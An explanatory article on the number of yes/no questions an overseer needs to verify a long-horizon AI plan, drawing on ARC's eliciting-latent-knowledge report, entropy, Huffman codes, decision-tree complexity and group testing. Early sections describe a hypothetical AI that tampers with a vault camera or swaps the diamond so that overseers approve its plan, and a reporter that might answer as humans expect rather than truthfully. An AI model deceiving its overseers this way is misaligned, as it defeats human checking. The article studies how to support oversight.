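# How many yes/no questions it takes to verify a long-horizon AI plan

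## The setting: an overseer, a plan and a truthful reporter

Verification by questions lets people check a plan that they cannot follow in full. An AI system proposes the plan, and a person or team (the *overseer*) asks yes/no or short-answer questions about its consequences before approving or rejecting it. Working out how many questions this takes is partly a mathematical problem, similar to the game Twenty Questions, and information theory has had tools for it since the 1940s. It is also a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment researchers worry that the most effective AI systems will pick plans no human can understand, and that someone will use those systems anyway.

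### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a learned *predictor*, which takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve of.

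People can follow some of these action sequences, but many are "much too complicated for humans to directly follow". One such sequence may stop a robber. Another may replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted videos look alike, so an overseer who judges by video alone approves both. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them, but they do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan may get round every sensor, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

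Their preferred remedy relies on the fact that the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it could not have foreseen what the camera would show afterwards. They propose to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The overseer asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the overseer rejects the plan without needing to know how the theft would have worked. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra likewise says that the robber's technology may be beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand the result, a missing diamond.

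This makes long plans much easier to oversee, because the overseer can ask about a plan's consequences without examining the means. However, Christiano and colleagues mostly want answers to questions that already have a clear meaning for the human, which they call *narrow* elicitation. Whether such questions are enough for safety is a separate matter.

### The assumption that the reporter tells the truth

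Counting questions makes little sense if the answers may be false, so the basic counts assume a truthful reporter. The word needs some care. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it gives the value that the system itself takes to be most probable. Their example is an AI that reads weather reports with figures for temperature, rainfall and wind, and then has to say whether the sun was shining. Its best guess may be wrong, in which case the answer is honest and untrue. The counting needs truth: the predictor has to be right about what the plan will bring about, and the reporter has to pass that on. (Friedl and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable system in a position to infer the right answer, so the gap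 may narrow as systems improve.)

Nobody yet knows how to train such a reporter with confidence. The obvious method is to train on questions that people can check and hope that the good behaviour carries over to questions they cannot, but a reporter could do equally well in training by merely answering as a human would. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to be well on the way to solving the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand why it is so difficult. Friedl and colleagues gave an account of the difficulty in 2026, proving that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct.

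The theorem applies to training strategies that are indifferent between systems that perform equally well in training, and to evaluators who would make mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions. Such training may still produce an honest reporter, but it cannot guarantee one. The theorem also leaves room for methods that look inside the system, which Friedl and colleagues recommend as a direction for experiments, though they offer no solution of their own. A truthful reporter is therefore still a research goal in 2026, and an overseer cannot count on having one.

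The assumption is still useful because it describes the overseer's best case. Any questioning strategy that works when answers are occasionally false also works when they are all true, so if ten questions are too few with a truthful reporter, they are also too few with an unreliable one. But ten questions may be enough with a truthful reporter and still be far too few with an unreliable one.

### A flood-defence plan with 1,024 steps

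Suppose a coastal authority asks an AI for a ten-year flood-defence plan. The AI returns 1,024 steps, including surveys, land purchases, embankments, pumping stations, control software for the gates, and maintenance contracts. Each step is either sound or defective, and the authority will accept the plan only if every step is sound.

The *outcome space* is the set of all ways the plan could turn out, at a stated level of detail. Here an outcome is a list of 1,024 marks, each "sound" or "defective", so there are $2^{1024}$ possible outcomes, a number with 309 digits. The level of detail is a choice, and an authority that cared only whether the town floods would need only two outcomes. Christiano and colleagues mention a predictor facing $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible videos, too many to list with a probability for each.

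The *acceptability function* is the rule that sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. In the flood-defence plan, exactly one outcome is acceptable, the one with 1,024 sound steps.

Real plans don't fit this rule so neatly. An embankment can be ten centimetres too low, which makes it neither fully sound nor clearly defective. A sensible authority would tolerate a misprinted sign. Two steps can each be fine alone but fail together, as when a new road cuts off access to a pumping station. Later sections relax the rule, but for now it keeps the arithmetic simple.

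### Questions, bits and entropy

A yes/no question divides the outcome space into the outcomes for which the answer is yes and those for which it is no, so mathematically a question is a set of outcomes. The overseer's *question repertoire* is the collection of questions that the overseer can pose and whose answers the overseer understands. It matters because most sets of outcomes have no description that a person could say, let alone understand. The repertoire includes "Is step 212 defective?" and perhaps "Will any of the pumping stations fail?"

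Theorists of Twenty Questions call the same idea a set of allowed questions. In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) ask how small this set can be before the questioner needs to ask more questions. For $n$ outcomes arranged in a line, they show that a set of about $2n$ simple questions, of the forms "Does it come before c?" and "Is it c?", does nearly as well as the set of all $2^n$ questions. So a small set can be good enough if it contains the right questions, but this result is not much help to the coastal authority. With $2^{1024}$ outcomes, even a set of $2n$ questions would be absurdly large, and defect patterns have no natural order that would make "before" meaningful to an engineer.

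The information an answer can convey is measured in *bits*. Shannon (1948) credits the word to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and $N$ such devices have $2^N$ possible states. Likewise, one yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and $k$ answers can come out in at most $2^k$ different ways.

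An answer carries less than a bit if the overseer could have guessed it. Shannon's measure of uncertainty, *entropy*, takes this into account. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely. For example, a pumping station might open on time with probability 1/2, open late with probability 1/3 or never open with probability 1/6, which are probabilities Shannon used as an illustration. The three terms of the sum are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.43, so the entropy is about 1.46 bits, a little under the 1.58 bits for three equally likely outcomes.

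For the whole flood-defence plan, the entropy depends on what the overseer believes about the steps. Suppose the overseer believes that defects occur independently. If each step were as likely to be defective as sound, the entropy would be 1,024 bits. If each had a 1% chance of being defective, it would be about 83 bits, even though the number of possible outcomes would be the same.

Dagan and colleagues restate the classical result that, when any yes/no question is allowed, the best strategy for identifying the outcome needs on average at least $H$ questions and fewer than $H + 1$, where $H$ is the entropy. For the pumping station, the best strategy's average is therefore between 1.46 and 2.46 questions.

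### Questioning strategies and how to count them

A *decision tree* describes a questioning strategy. Each branching point holds a question, each branch corresponds to one of its answers, and each leaf at the end of a path holds a conclusion. The *depth* of the tree is the number of questions on its longest path. A good tree for the pumping station begins with "Will it open on time?" If the answer is yes, the overseer stops. If it is no, the overseer asks "Will it open at all?" and then knows the outcome. This tree has a depth of two, but one question is enough half the time, so the average number of questions is 1.5, just above the entropy.

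That strategy is *adaptive* because the overseer chooses each question based on earlier answers, asking the second only after a "no". With a *fixed* list, the overseer writes both questions beforehand and asks both regardless of the first answer. The adaptive strategy saves half a question on average and nothing in the worst case, but a fixed list lets several people work through the questions at once.

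*Worst-case* and *average* counts can differ greatly. Suppose the coastal authority asks about the 1,024 steps in order and stops at the first defective one. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being defective, the average is about 100 questions and the worst case is 1,024. The authority reaches the worst case only when the plan is entirely sound or its only defect is in the last step. The average is low because most defective plans are rejected early, but approving a plan always takes all 1,024 questions.

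The best tree by one measure can be a poor tree by the other. *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation* (2013) shows that the tree with the lowest expected cost sometimes has a worst-case cost much larger than necessary. It also gives a method for building a single tree that stays within a factor on the order of $\log n$ of the optimum on both measures, where $n$ is the number of possible outcomes. When the task is to find out exactly which outcome holds, no fast algorithm can give a fundamentally better guarantee on either measure unless P equals NP, which is widely believed to be false. So even when a few questions would be enough, an overseer may have great trouble working out which ones to ask.

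For oversight, it is usually safer to prepare for the worst-case number of questions than for the average. An average is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and an overseer has little basis for estimating them when the plan is of a new kind. The standard definitions also allow a tree of questions to leave outcomes out. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (2021) requires a valid tree to have a leaf only for each outcome with a probability above zero, so the tree may omit an outcome that the overseer has wrongly ruled out.

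### Identifying, judging and locating

An overseer with a list of questions may have any of three goals, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on the goal.

*Identifying the outcome* means finding out the state of all 1,024 steps. This is the kind of task players face in Twenty Questions, and the one the entropy result above applies to. Since $k$ answers can come out in at most $2^k$ ways, telling $2^{1024}$ outcomes apart takes at least 1,024 yes/no questions in the worst case. Asking about each step in turn takes exactly that many.

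*Judging the outcome* means finding out only whether it is acceptable, which is all an approval decision requires. *Trading Off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems* (2014) formalizes this by grouping outcomes into classes and ending the questioning as soon as all the outcomes still possible belong to the same class. In the flood-defence plan, a single "yes" to "Is step 212 defective?" ends the questioning, even though $2^{1023}$ outcomes are still possible. Identification is the special case in which every outcome forms its own class.

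A method designed for identification can waste questions when the task is to judge. *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (2009) contains a toy case in which one question is enough to settle which group an unknown object belongs to. The standard method needs two for some of the objects because it ignores the groups when it selects questions. Each group can't simply be treated as a single large object, because the answer to a question can differ between members of the same group. For instance, two flood-defence outcomes can both be unacceptable but differ on whether step 212 is at fault.

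*Locating a fault* means identifying a defective step. The authority will want to do this if it hopes to fix a rejected plan, because after a verdict of "unacceptable", any of the 1,024 steps could still be to blame. The repair crew doesn't need the complete outcome. But after the crew fixes the step, the authority has to judge the plan again, because it may have learned nothing about the other 1,023 steps from the answers that led to the defect.

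## Why the size of the outcome space does not fix the number of questions

The flood-defence plan has $2^{1024}$ possible outcomes, but the authority only has to judge the outcome, not identify it. Information theory sets a minimum number of yes/no questions for identifying an outcome, and this minimum rises with the number of possible outcomes. It does not apply to judging the outcome, so the number of outcomes alone does not make the plan hopeless to check.

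### The minimum for identifying an outcome

Since $q$ yes/no answers can come out in at most $2^q$ ways, they can separate at most $2^q$ outcomes. Adaptive questioning doesn't get round this. The earlier answers determine the next question, so two outcomes that have given the same answers so far also lead to the same next question. To identify one of $N$ outcomes, the overseer therefore needs $2^q \geq N$, or

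$$q \geq \log_2 N .$$

This minimum, rounded up, is also enough if the overseer may ask any question. The overseer numbers the outcomes in binary and asks for one digit at a time. Gill and Wu (2010), in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*, use this arithmetic to explain the parlour game's name, since twenty answers can separate $2^{20}$ objects, a little over a million. For the flood-defence plan, the binary digits are the marks on the 1,024 steps.

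The minimum number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it is much smaller than the size of the outcome space suggests. Adding a step to the plan doubles the number of outcomes but adds only one question. At a minute per question, the authority could learn the state of all 1,024 steps in about 17 hours. Identifying one of a predictor's $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible videos would take nearly two years of continuous questioning.

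When some outcomes are more likely than others, the average number of questions can be lower, because it depends on the entropy of the outcomes. With a 1% chance of a defect in each step, the average falls from 1,024 questions to about 83, but only if the overseer chooses the questions based on the probabilities.

### How a Huffman code becomes a questioning strategy

David Huffman published a method for doing this in 1952. It gives each outcome a binary codeword, shorter for likely outcomes and longer for unlikely ones. The method joins the two least likely outcomes into a group with their combined probability, then repeats this step with the groups and outcomes that remain until everything is in one group. Each join becomes a question in a decision tree, and the last join becomes the first question.

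One floodgate has four possible outcomes in a storm. Huffman's method first joins the two outcomes that each have probability 1/8, then joins that pair with "closes late", and finally adds "closes on time".

| Outcome | Probability | Codeword | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes on time | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes late | 1/4 | 01 | 2 |
| Jams half-open | 1/8 | 001 | 3 |
| Does not move | 1/8 | 000 | 3 |

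Each digit is the answer to a question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The overseer asks "Will it close on time?", then, if necessary, "Will it close late?" and "Will it jam half-open?" No codeword is the beginning of another, so the overseer always knows when to stop. The average is 1.75 questions, which equals the entropy because each question splits the remaining probability in half and so yields one bit.

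If the probabilities change to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the best first question divides the four outcomes into two pairs, for example "Will it close fully, whether on time or late?" Every outcome then takes two questions, slightly more than the entropy of 1.97. Asking about the outcomes one by one, as before, would take 2.1 on average. So the overseer may need different questions for the same floodgate when the forecast changes.

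In the table, three "no" answers lead the overseer to conclude, by elimination, that the gate will not move. A cautious overseer might want to ask about that outcome directly, because elimination is reliable only if the list of outcomes is complete. Gill and Wu studied a version of the game in which every round must end with a "yes" to a question that names the object. The average still lies between $H$ and $H + 1$, but the requirement can change which strategy is best. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, asking about the outcomes one by one now takes 2.3 questions on average, and the strategy based on pairs takes 2.4.

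### Short answers with more than two options

If each answer is one of $k$ options, $q$ answers can come out in $k^q$ ways, so identifying one of $N$ outcomes takes at least

$$\log_k N = \frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 k}$$

questions. For the flood-defence plan this is 512 questions with four options and 256 with sixteen. An answer that names one of the 1,024 steps carries ten bits, which brings the minimum down to 103. Huffman's method carries over by joining $k$ groups at a time instead of two.

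Longer answers reduce the number of questions but not the total information the overseer has to read. For any fixed answer length $k$, a plan with twice as many independent steps still takes twice as many questions to identify in full.

### The verdict is a single bit

None of these minimums applies to approval, which only requires choosing between two verdicts. By the counting argument, the minimum for that choice is one question. If the authority can ask "Will all 1,024 steps be sound?" and get a truthful answer, that question is enough, as it would be for a plan with a million steps.

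The verdict usually carries much less than a bit. If each step has a 1% chance of being defective, the probability that all 1,024 steps are sound is about 1 in 29,500, and the entropy of the verdict is about 0.0006 bits. The authority can be almost sure of the verdict before it asks any questions, but it still has to ask them to verify the plan.

One bit can settle so much because the reporter does the computation behind it. In the SmartVault example, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that tracks what is at every position in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country". To answer a question about the diamond, their intended reporter searches the positions for the diamond and translates the result into the person's terms. This computation may be enormous, but the overseer reads only one word, so the number of questions measures the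 overseer's effort and not the reporter's computation.

How many fewer questions an overseer needs to judge a plan's outcome than to identify it depends on how well the available questions match the acceptability function. In *Classification via Two-Way Comparisons*, Chrobak and Young (2023) study this for ordered items, where the questioner can ask "Is it k?" and "Is it less than k?" and needs to find only the item's class. Decision trees that find only the class can be smaller and faster than trees that identify the item. This task arises when a compiler determines which version of a procedure applies to an object of a given type.

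Suppose a flood can peak at any of 1,024 heights, and every question must take the form "Is it less than x?" or "Is it x?" Identifying the height takes ten questions. If the acceptable heights are exactly those below 700, one question, "Is it less than 700?", is enough to judge whether the height is acceptable. Now suppose, artificially, that acceptable and unacceptable heights alternate. The decision tree must then separate each of the 1,023 neighbouring pairs. A "less than" question separates one such pair and an "is it" question at most two, so the tree needs at least 512 questions in total. A tree of depth nine has room for only 511, so judging the height takes ten questions, as many as identifying it. The two cases have the same possible outcomes and allowed questions, and differ only in which heights are acceptable.

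For ordered items, Chrobak and Young give an algorithm that finds the tree needing the fewest questions on average, in time at most proportional to $n^4$ for $n$ items. When the set of allowed questions is arbitrary, finding the best tree is NP-hard, even if each question picks out at most three items. If the allowed questions cannot separate two items in different classes, no valid tree exists.

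### How large a repertoire the overseer needs

Researchers know quite precisely how many more questions it takes to identify an outcome when only a limited set of questions is allowed. Dagan and colleagues look for sets that work well whatever the probabilities of the outcomes, which is useful to an overseer who must choose the set before seeing the plan.

For $n$ ordered outcomes, "before" and "is it" questions keep the average number of questions within one of the entropy. To do this, the questioner asks whether the most likely outcome is the answer if its probability is at least 0.3, and otherwise asks the "before" question that splits the probability most evenly.

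If the questioner can ask only "before" questions, the guarantee weakens to within two questions of the entropy. Suppose there are three outcomes in order and the middle one is almost certain. Asking "Is it the middle one?" usually settles the matter in one question, but a questioner limited to "before" questions needs two to rule out both neighbours. The same reasoning shows that any set of questions guaranteed to stay within one question of the entropy must include, for each outcome, a question that asks whether it is that outcome.

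A questioner willing to ask more questions can manage with a far smaller repertoire. The trick is to describe each outcome by several coordinates, as a six-digit number describes one of a million objects, and to ask about the coordinates separately: "Is the third digit 7?", "Is the third digit less than 4?" Each coordinate adds at most one question to the average. With $r$ coordinates (a whole number), the repertoire needs only $r(2\lceil n^{1/r}\rceil - 3)$ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million outcomes this gives:

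| Most extra questions above the entropy, on average | Questions in the repertoire |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,999,997 |
| 2 | 3,994 |
| 3 | 591 |
| 6 | 102 |
| 20 | 20 |

Dagan and colleagues prove that these sizes are within a factor of about 5.4 of the best possible. A repertoire needs at least $\log_2 n$ questions to identify every outcome, even if the questioner asks all of them, so the smallest workable repertoire for a million outcomes has twenty questions.

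Playing exactly optimally requires a much larger repertoire, about $1.25^n$ questions, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For 100 outcomes this is around five billion, whereas 197 "before" and "is it" questions are enough to stay within one question of the entropy. The repertoire has to be so large because, when every probability is a power of one half, an optimal questioner must split the remaining probability exactly in half at every turn, and the repertoire must contain suitable splits for every such set of probabilities. Dagan and colleagues show that a random choice of questions is enough, but their best explicit construction is larger, at about $2^{n/2}$. If the questioner can use slightly more questions than the optimal average, such as a tenth of a question more, the necessary repertoire grows only as a power of $n$.

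A later paper, *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, shows that exactly optimal play needs a set of at least about $1.236^n$ questions for every $n$. It also extends the $1.25^n$ result to answers with $d$ options, replacing 1.25 with $1 + (d-1)/d^{d/(d-1)}$. This value is about 1.38 for three options and 1.47 for four, and it approaches 2 as the number of options grows. Allowing more options per answer therefore reduces the number of questions asked but increases the number the questioner must have ready.

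### What this means for an overseer with a limited vocabulary

These theorems should reassure people who worry that ordinary language is too coarse. An overseer doesn't need the perfect question at every turn, and a small, well-chosen set of possible questions can work almost as well. Having five billion questions to choose from instead of 197 saves the overseer less than one question on average.

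The flood-defence plan, though, has far too many outcomes for a repertoire that names each one. The smallest repertoire that can identify the outcome has 1,024 questions, for example "Is step 1 defective?", "Is step 2 defective?" and so on. As a compromise, the authority could group the steps into 128 blocks of eight. Each block would have 256 possible patterns of defects, and the coordinate method would need a repertoire of 65,152 questions. If each step had a 1% chance of a defect, the authority could then identify the outcome with an average of at most 211 questions. Most of the questions in the repertoire would be about particular patterns of defects. An engineer could understand these questions but would rarely have a reason to ask them.

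The theorems also concern averages and identification, so they don't guarantee a quick verdict. A repertoire can be excellent for identifying the outcome and still lack the one question that would settle whether that outcome is acceptable. Conversely, "Will all the steps be sound?" is nearly useless for finding out which steps are defective, because it tests for only one of the $2^{1024}$ outcomes, but it is the only question the authority needs for approval.

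### Is a vast outcome space hopeless to oversee?

*AGI Ruin*, a list of AI dangers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people cannot check the proposals of an AI more capable than they are. The AI considers options that people would miss, and its actions take effect in a world they only partly understand, so they cannot tell from a proposal whether its consequences will be good. This is a strong argument against an overseer who relies on personal knowledge to foresee every effect of a plan. It is much weaker against an overseer with a truthful reporter, because that overseer needs only a verdict and can leave most of the effects unexamined. MIRI would presumably doubt that the reporter is truthful, since *AGI Ruin* also warns that a sufficiently aware AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive people. But whether the reporter's answers are true does not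 depend on the size of the outcome space.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes this worry more quantitative with a simple model of people working with AI. Liang assumes that a task consists of many separate decisions and that any meaningful check must inspect at least some fraction of the output, so checking a task twice as long takes twice the effort. In Liang's main simulations, checking a decision usually takes a twentieth as much effort as specifying one. At that rate, checking a 1,024-step plan would take as much effort as specifying about 51 steps.

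Liang says that this is an assumption, and that it fails where a machine can check the result, as with formal proofs or automated tests. In those cases the human effort can stay constant as the task grows. A truthful answer to "Will all the steps be sound?" would have the same effect. Liang also points out that learning how far to trust an AI takes experience in proportion to the size of the task. This seems right for reporters as well, and the number of questions doesn't measure that effort.

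A counting argument shows that the intuition is roughly right for almost all acceptability functions. Each of $N$ outcomes can be acceptable or not, so there are $2^N$ such functions. If the overseer can ask any question of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are about $2^{6644}$ possible questions, far more than anyone could read. A strategy of depth $q$ contains fewer than $2^q$ questions and at most $2^q$ verdicts, so there are at most $2^{6645 \times 2^q}$ different strategies. For the flood-defence plan with $q = 1{,}011$, these strategies can compute only a vanishing share of the $2^{2^{1024}}$ acceptability functions. Almost all of the functions therefore take at least 1,012 questions to judge, nearly as many as it takes to identify the outcome.

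So yes/no oversight is hopeless for an arbitrary rule about what is acceptable. But nobody could write such a rule down, and the standards people apply are far from arbitrary. If an overseer can state its standard as twenty requirements and ask about each one, it needs at most twenty questions, however many outcomes there are. Standards are harder to check when people can recognize an acceptable outcome but can't spell out what makes it acceptable. An overseer could still ask "Is the outcome acceptable?", but the reporter would then have to know what the overseer means by "acceptable" as well as what will happen. Christiano and colleagues avoid relying on the reporter to know this meaning by concentrating on questions that are already clear.

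The number of questions therefore depends on how briefly the overseer can express the standard in questions the reporter can answer. The flood-defence standard fits in one sentence, but if the authority can ask about only one step at a time, approving the plan still takes all 1,024 questions.

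## Checking a plan part by part and drilling down

An authority that can ask about only one step at a time is computing a *Boolean function*, a rule that turns a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. If 1 stands for a defective step and 0 for a sound one, the flood-defence rule is the function OR, which gives 1 (reject) if any of its 1,024 inputs is 1, and 0 (approve) otherwise. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) surveys how many inputs a questioner must check to be certain of such a function's value. It uses $D(f)$ for the depth of the shallowest decision tree that computes $f$. For the flood-defence rule, $D(f)$ is 1,024, but other rules need as few as eleven questions for plans of about the same size.

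### Certificates, and why approval costs more than rejection

A *certificate* is a set of answers that settles the verdict, because every outcome that agrees with those answers has the same verdict. The single answer "step 212 is defective" is a certificate for rejecting the flood-defence plan. A certificate for approving the plan must contain all 1,024 answers. If it left out step 700, an outcome whose only defect is in step 700 would agree with every answer in it, and the authority would approve a defective plan.

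A different approval rule can reverse this asymmetry. If the plan had to provide one usable emergency shelter and listed 1,024 candidate sites, the authority could approve it after finding one usable site, but would have to learn that all 1,024 were unusable before rejecting it.

Tolerating a few defects hardly reduces the worst-case number of questions. An authority willing to accept up to ten defective steps can approve after 1,014 "sound" answers and reject after eleven "defective" ones. In the worst case it still asks all 1,024 questions, because the first 1,023 answers may include exactly ten defects, and then the verdict depends on the last step. Buhrman and de Wolf report a theorem that if a rule's verdict depends only on the number of defective steps, and isn't the same for every number, then the worst case for long plans is close to one question per step.

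Redundancy helps more. If the 1,024 steps form 32 groups of 32 and each group needs only one sound step, as with a bank of interchangeable pumps, then one "sound" answer from each group certifies the plan. Refuting it takes 32 "defective" answers from a single group. If every step is sound, the authority can approve the plan after 32 questions.

The worst case for the pump plan is still 1,024 questions. *On Condensation of Block Sensitivity, Certificate Complexity and the AND (and OR)* (Nalli, Polisetty and Sarma, 2026) analyses this function by imagining an opponent who decides each answer only when the question is asked. The opponent answers "defective" until only one step in a group remains, and answers "sound" for that one. The only exception is the very last question, which the opponent can answer either way. Until the authority asks it, the plan would be acceptable if all the remaining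 steps were sound and unacceptable if they were all defective, so the authority can't stop early. Either outcome has a certificate of 32 answers, but the authority doesn't know which 32 questions to ask unless, say, a second AI points them out.

When both verdicts have short certificates, the number of questions does stay small. If every acceptable outcome has a certificate of at most $a$ answers and every unacceptable outcome has one of at most $r$, then

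$$D(f) \leq a \times r .$$

An approval certificate and a rejection certificate must disagree about at least one step, since otherwise some outcome would agree with both. So when the authority asks about every step in one possible rejection certificate, it also learns at least one entry of every approval certificate. After $a$ rounds of at most $r$ questions each, it knows every entry of every approval certificate and therefore the verdict. If both kinds of certificate have five answers, 25 questions are enough for a plan of any length. In the pump plan, both kinds have 32 answers, so the bound is $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ questions, which is exactly the number needed in the worst case.

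### A contingent plan that needs eleven questions

Even the most convenient rule needs a minimum number of questions if every part of the plan can matter. A tree of depth $d$ has room for at most $2^d - 1$ questions. An input that sometimes affects the verdict must appear somewhere in the tree, so for $n$ such inputs $n \leq 2^d - 1$, and therefore

$$d \geq \log_2 (n+1) .$$

Between this minimum and the maximum of $n$, everything depends on the structure of the function.

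Plans with contingencies can come very close to the minimum. Suppose the version of the flood defences that the authority builds depends on ten yes/no conditions, such as whether the government grant arrives, whether the northern landowners sell and whether the old sluice passes inspection. The conditions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and the plan has a separate branch for each. The authority will carry out only the selected branch, so only that branch has to be sound. Computer scientists call this the *address function*, because the first ten inputs give the address of the one other input that matters. Here it has 1,034 inputs, ten for the conditions and 1,024 for the branches.

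An adaptive questioner asks about the ten switches and then about the branch they select, which takes eleven questions. No strategy does better, because a decision tree of depth ten contains at most 1,023 questions and the function depends on 1,034 inputs. A fixed list must include all 1,034. If it left out a branch, it would fail whenever the switches selected that branch. If it left out a switch, the authority couldn't tell which of two branches was selected, and one might be sound and the other not. Adaptivity can hardly save more than this, because for a function that depends on $n$ inputs, a fixed list needs at most $n$ questions and an adaptive strategy needs at least $\log_2(n+1)$.

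The saving depends on the reporter knowing how the switches will turn out. If the grant decision comes in year three and nobody can predict it, the authority has to check the branches for both outcomes. With ten unpredictable switches, it has to check all 1,024 branches. It could instead approve the plan in stages, checking each branch after the relevant conditions have settled.

Tossing coins can also save questions without any loss of certainty. Suppose the plan needs both of its halves to work, each half needs at least one of its two quarters, each quarter needs both of its parts, and so on for ten levels, down to 1,024 steps. A strategy with a fixed order needs all 1,024 questions in the worst case. Buhrman and de Wolf describe a method that picks one of the two parts at random at each level, evaluates it, and looks at the other only if the first hasn't settled the matter. It is always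 right, and its expected number of questions grows as about $n^{0.754}$, which is roughly 186 for 1,024 steps if one ignores constant factors. Coin tosses don't help the original flood-defence plan in this way, because its only approval certificate contains every step. (Random spot checks, which accept some risk of error, are a different method.)

All of these savings rely on structure in the rule. Buhrman and de Wolf show that almost all Boolean functions require exactly $n$ questions in the worst case.

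### Group questions

So far each question has concerned one step. If the reporter can answer "Is any of steps 1 to 512 defective?", the authority can ask a much stronger kind of question. The formal model is the *OR-decision tree*, in which each question asks whether at least one input in a chosen set is 1.

The authority can detect a fault with one question, "Is any of the 1,024 steps defective?" If the answer is yes, the authority can drill down by asking whether any of steps 1 to 512 is defective, then asking the same about half of whichever block contains a fault, and so on. Each answer halves the block, so ten more questions identify a single defective step. If several steps are defective, this procedure finds the first one, provided the authority always asks about the earlier half.

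Finding every defect takes longer, and the counting argument for identifying an outcome gives the minimum. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ defective steps out of $n$, so

$$q \geq \log_2 \binom{n}{k} .$$

Two defects among 1,024 steps can occur in 523,776 ways, so finding them takes a minimum of 19 questions. This is the basic bound of *group testing*, the branch of search theory for finding a few defective items by testing them in batches. Repeated bisection comes close to the minimum when defects are few. If the authority doesn't know how many defects there are, it also has to ask after each discovery whether any later step is defective, until the answer is no.

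| Defective steps | Minimum, if the number is known | Bisection, if the number is known | Bisection, if the number is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 | 34 |
| 10 | 79 | 100 | 111 |

If each step has a 1% chance of being defective, the plan has about ten defects on average, and bisection finds them all in an average of at most 114 questions. The entropy limit means that no method can average fewer than about 83. With more than about 90 defects, bisection may take more questions than checking each step individually.

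The number of questions a group strategy needs therefore depends mainly on how many defects it finds. Nalli and colleagues explain this with a general relation due to Loff and Mukhopadhyay. A person can follow any strategy made of single-step questions on the assumption that every answer will be "sound". Group questions can test that assumption for many steps at once, and if it fails, bisection finds the first step at which it failed. Runs of "sound" answers then take very few questions, while each "defective" answer takes about $\log_2 n$. The saving is limited, because a person restricted to single-step questions can imitate a group question by checking the steps in the group until the first defect turns up, so each group question replaces at most one "defective" answer.

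The limit matters for the pump plan because the opponent's outcome produces 993 "defective" answers. Nalli and colleagues show that asking "Is any of these steps defective?" about groups of steps therefore reduces the worst case only from 1,024 questions to 993. Asking "Is at least one of these steps sound?" about each bank of pumps settles the plan in 32 questions, so the authority has to choose group questions that fit its rule.

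Poorly chosen questions can also make locating a fault very slow. If the authority may ask only "Is step 212 the faulty one?", finding a single fault among 1,024 steps can take 1,023 questions, while bisection takes ten. In *Verification with Transfer*, Yueksel (2026) proves more generally that when there are $2^k$ equally likely answers and the only test is to submit a complete answer and learn whether it is right, certainty takes $2^k - 1$ submissions. Each well-chosen bit of other information halves the number of submissions needed.

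Yueksel also examines whether to ask all the informative questions first or to mix them with direct tests. Suppose a crew knows that one of 1,025 valves is faulty and is 99% sure that it is the main valve. The crew can test one valve directly by taking it apart, and it can ask ten questions that reveal the faulty valve's ten-digit binary label. There are only 1,024 labels, so the main valve shares its label with another valve. If the crew takes the main valve apart first, it asks an average of 0.1 questions. If it has to finish its questions before taking a valve apart, it asks at least 9.9 on average. Under a strict limit on questions and tests, the order makes no difference, because the worst case always requires all ten questions and the one test.

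### Thresholds and runs of defects

Bisection works even with single-step questions if every step after the first defective one is also defective. This happens, for example, when the surveyors get a reference level wrong and every later measurement inherits the error. One question about the last step then shows whether the whole plan is sound, because a sound last step implies that all the earlier ones are sound. If the last step is defective, ten more questions find the first defective step.

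A standard illustration in active learning, the study of learning systems that choose which examples people should label for them, follows the same pattern. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* considers cases arranged on a line, all negative below some unknown threshold and all positive above it. For example, suppose an embankment holds up to a certain water level and fails above it, and engineers want a rule that misjudges at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future floods. If they learn from randomly chosen floods, somebody must work out whether the embankment holds in about $1/\varepsilon$ of them. With active learning, they take the same number of floods, sort them by height and find the threshold by bisection, so somebody has to work out only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ results. For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten results instead of about a thousand.

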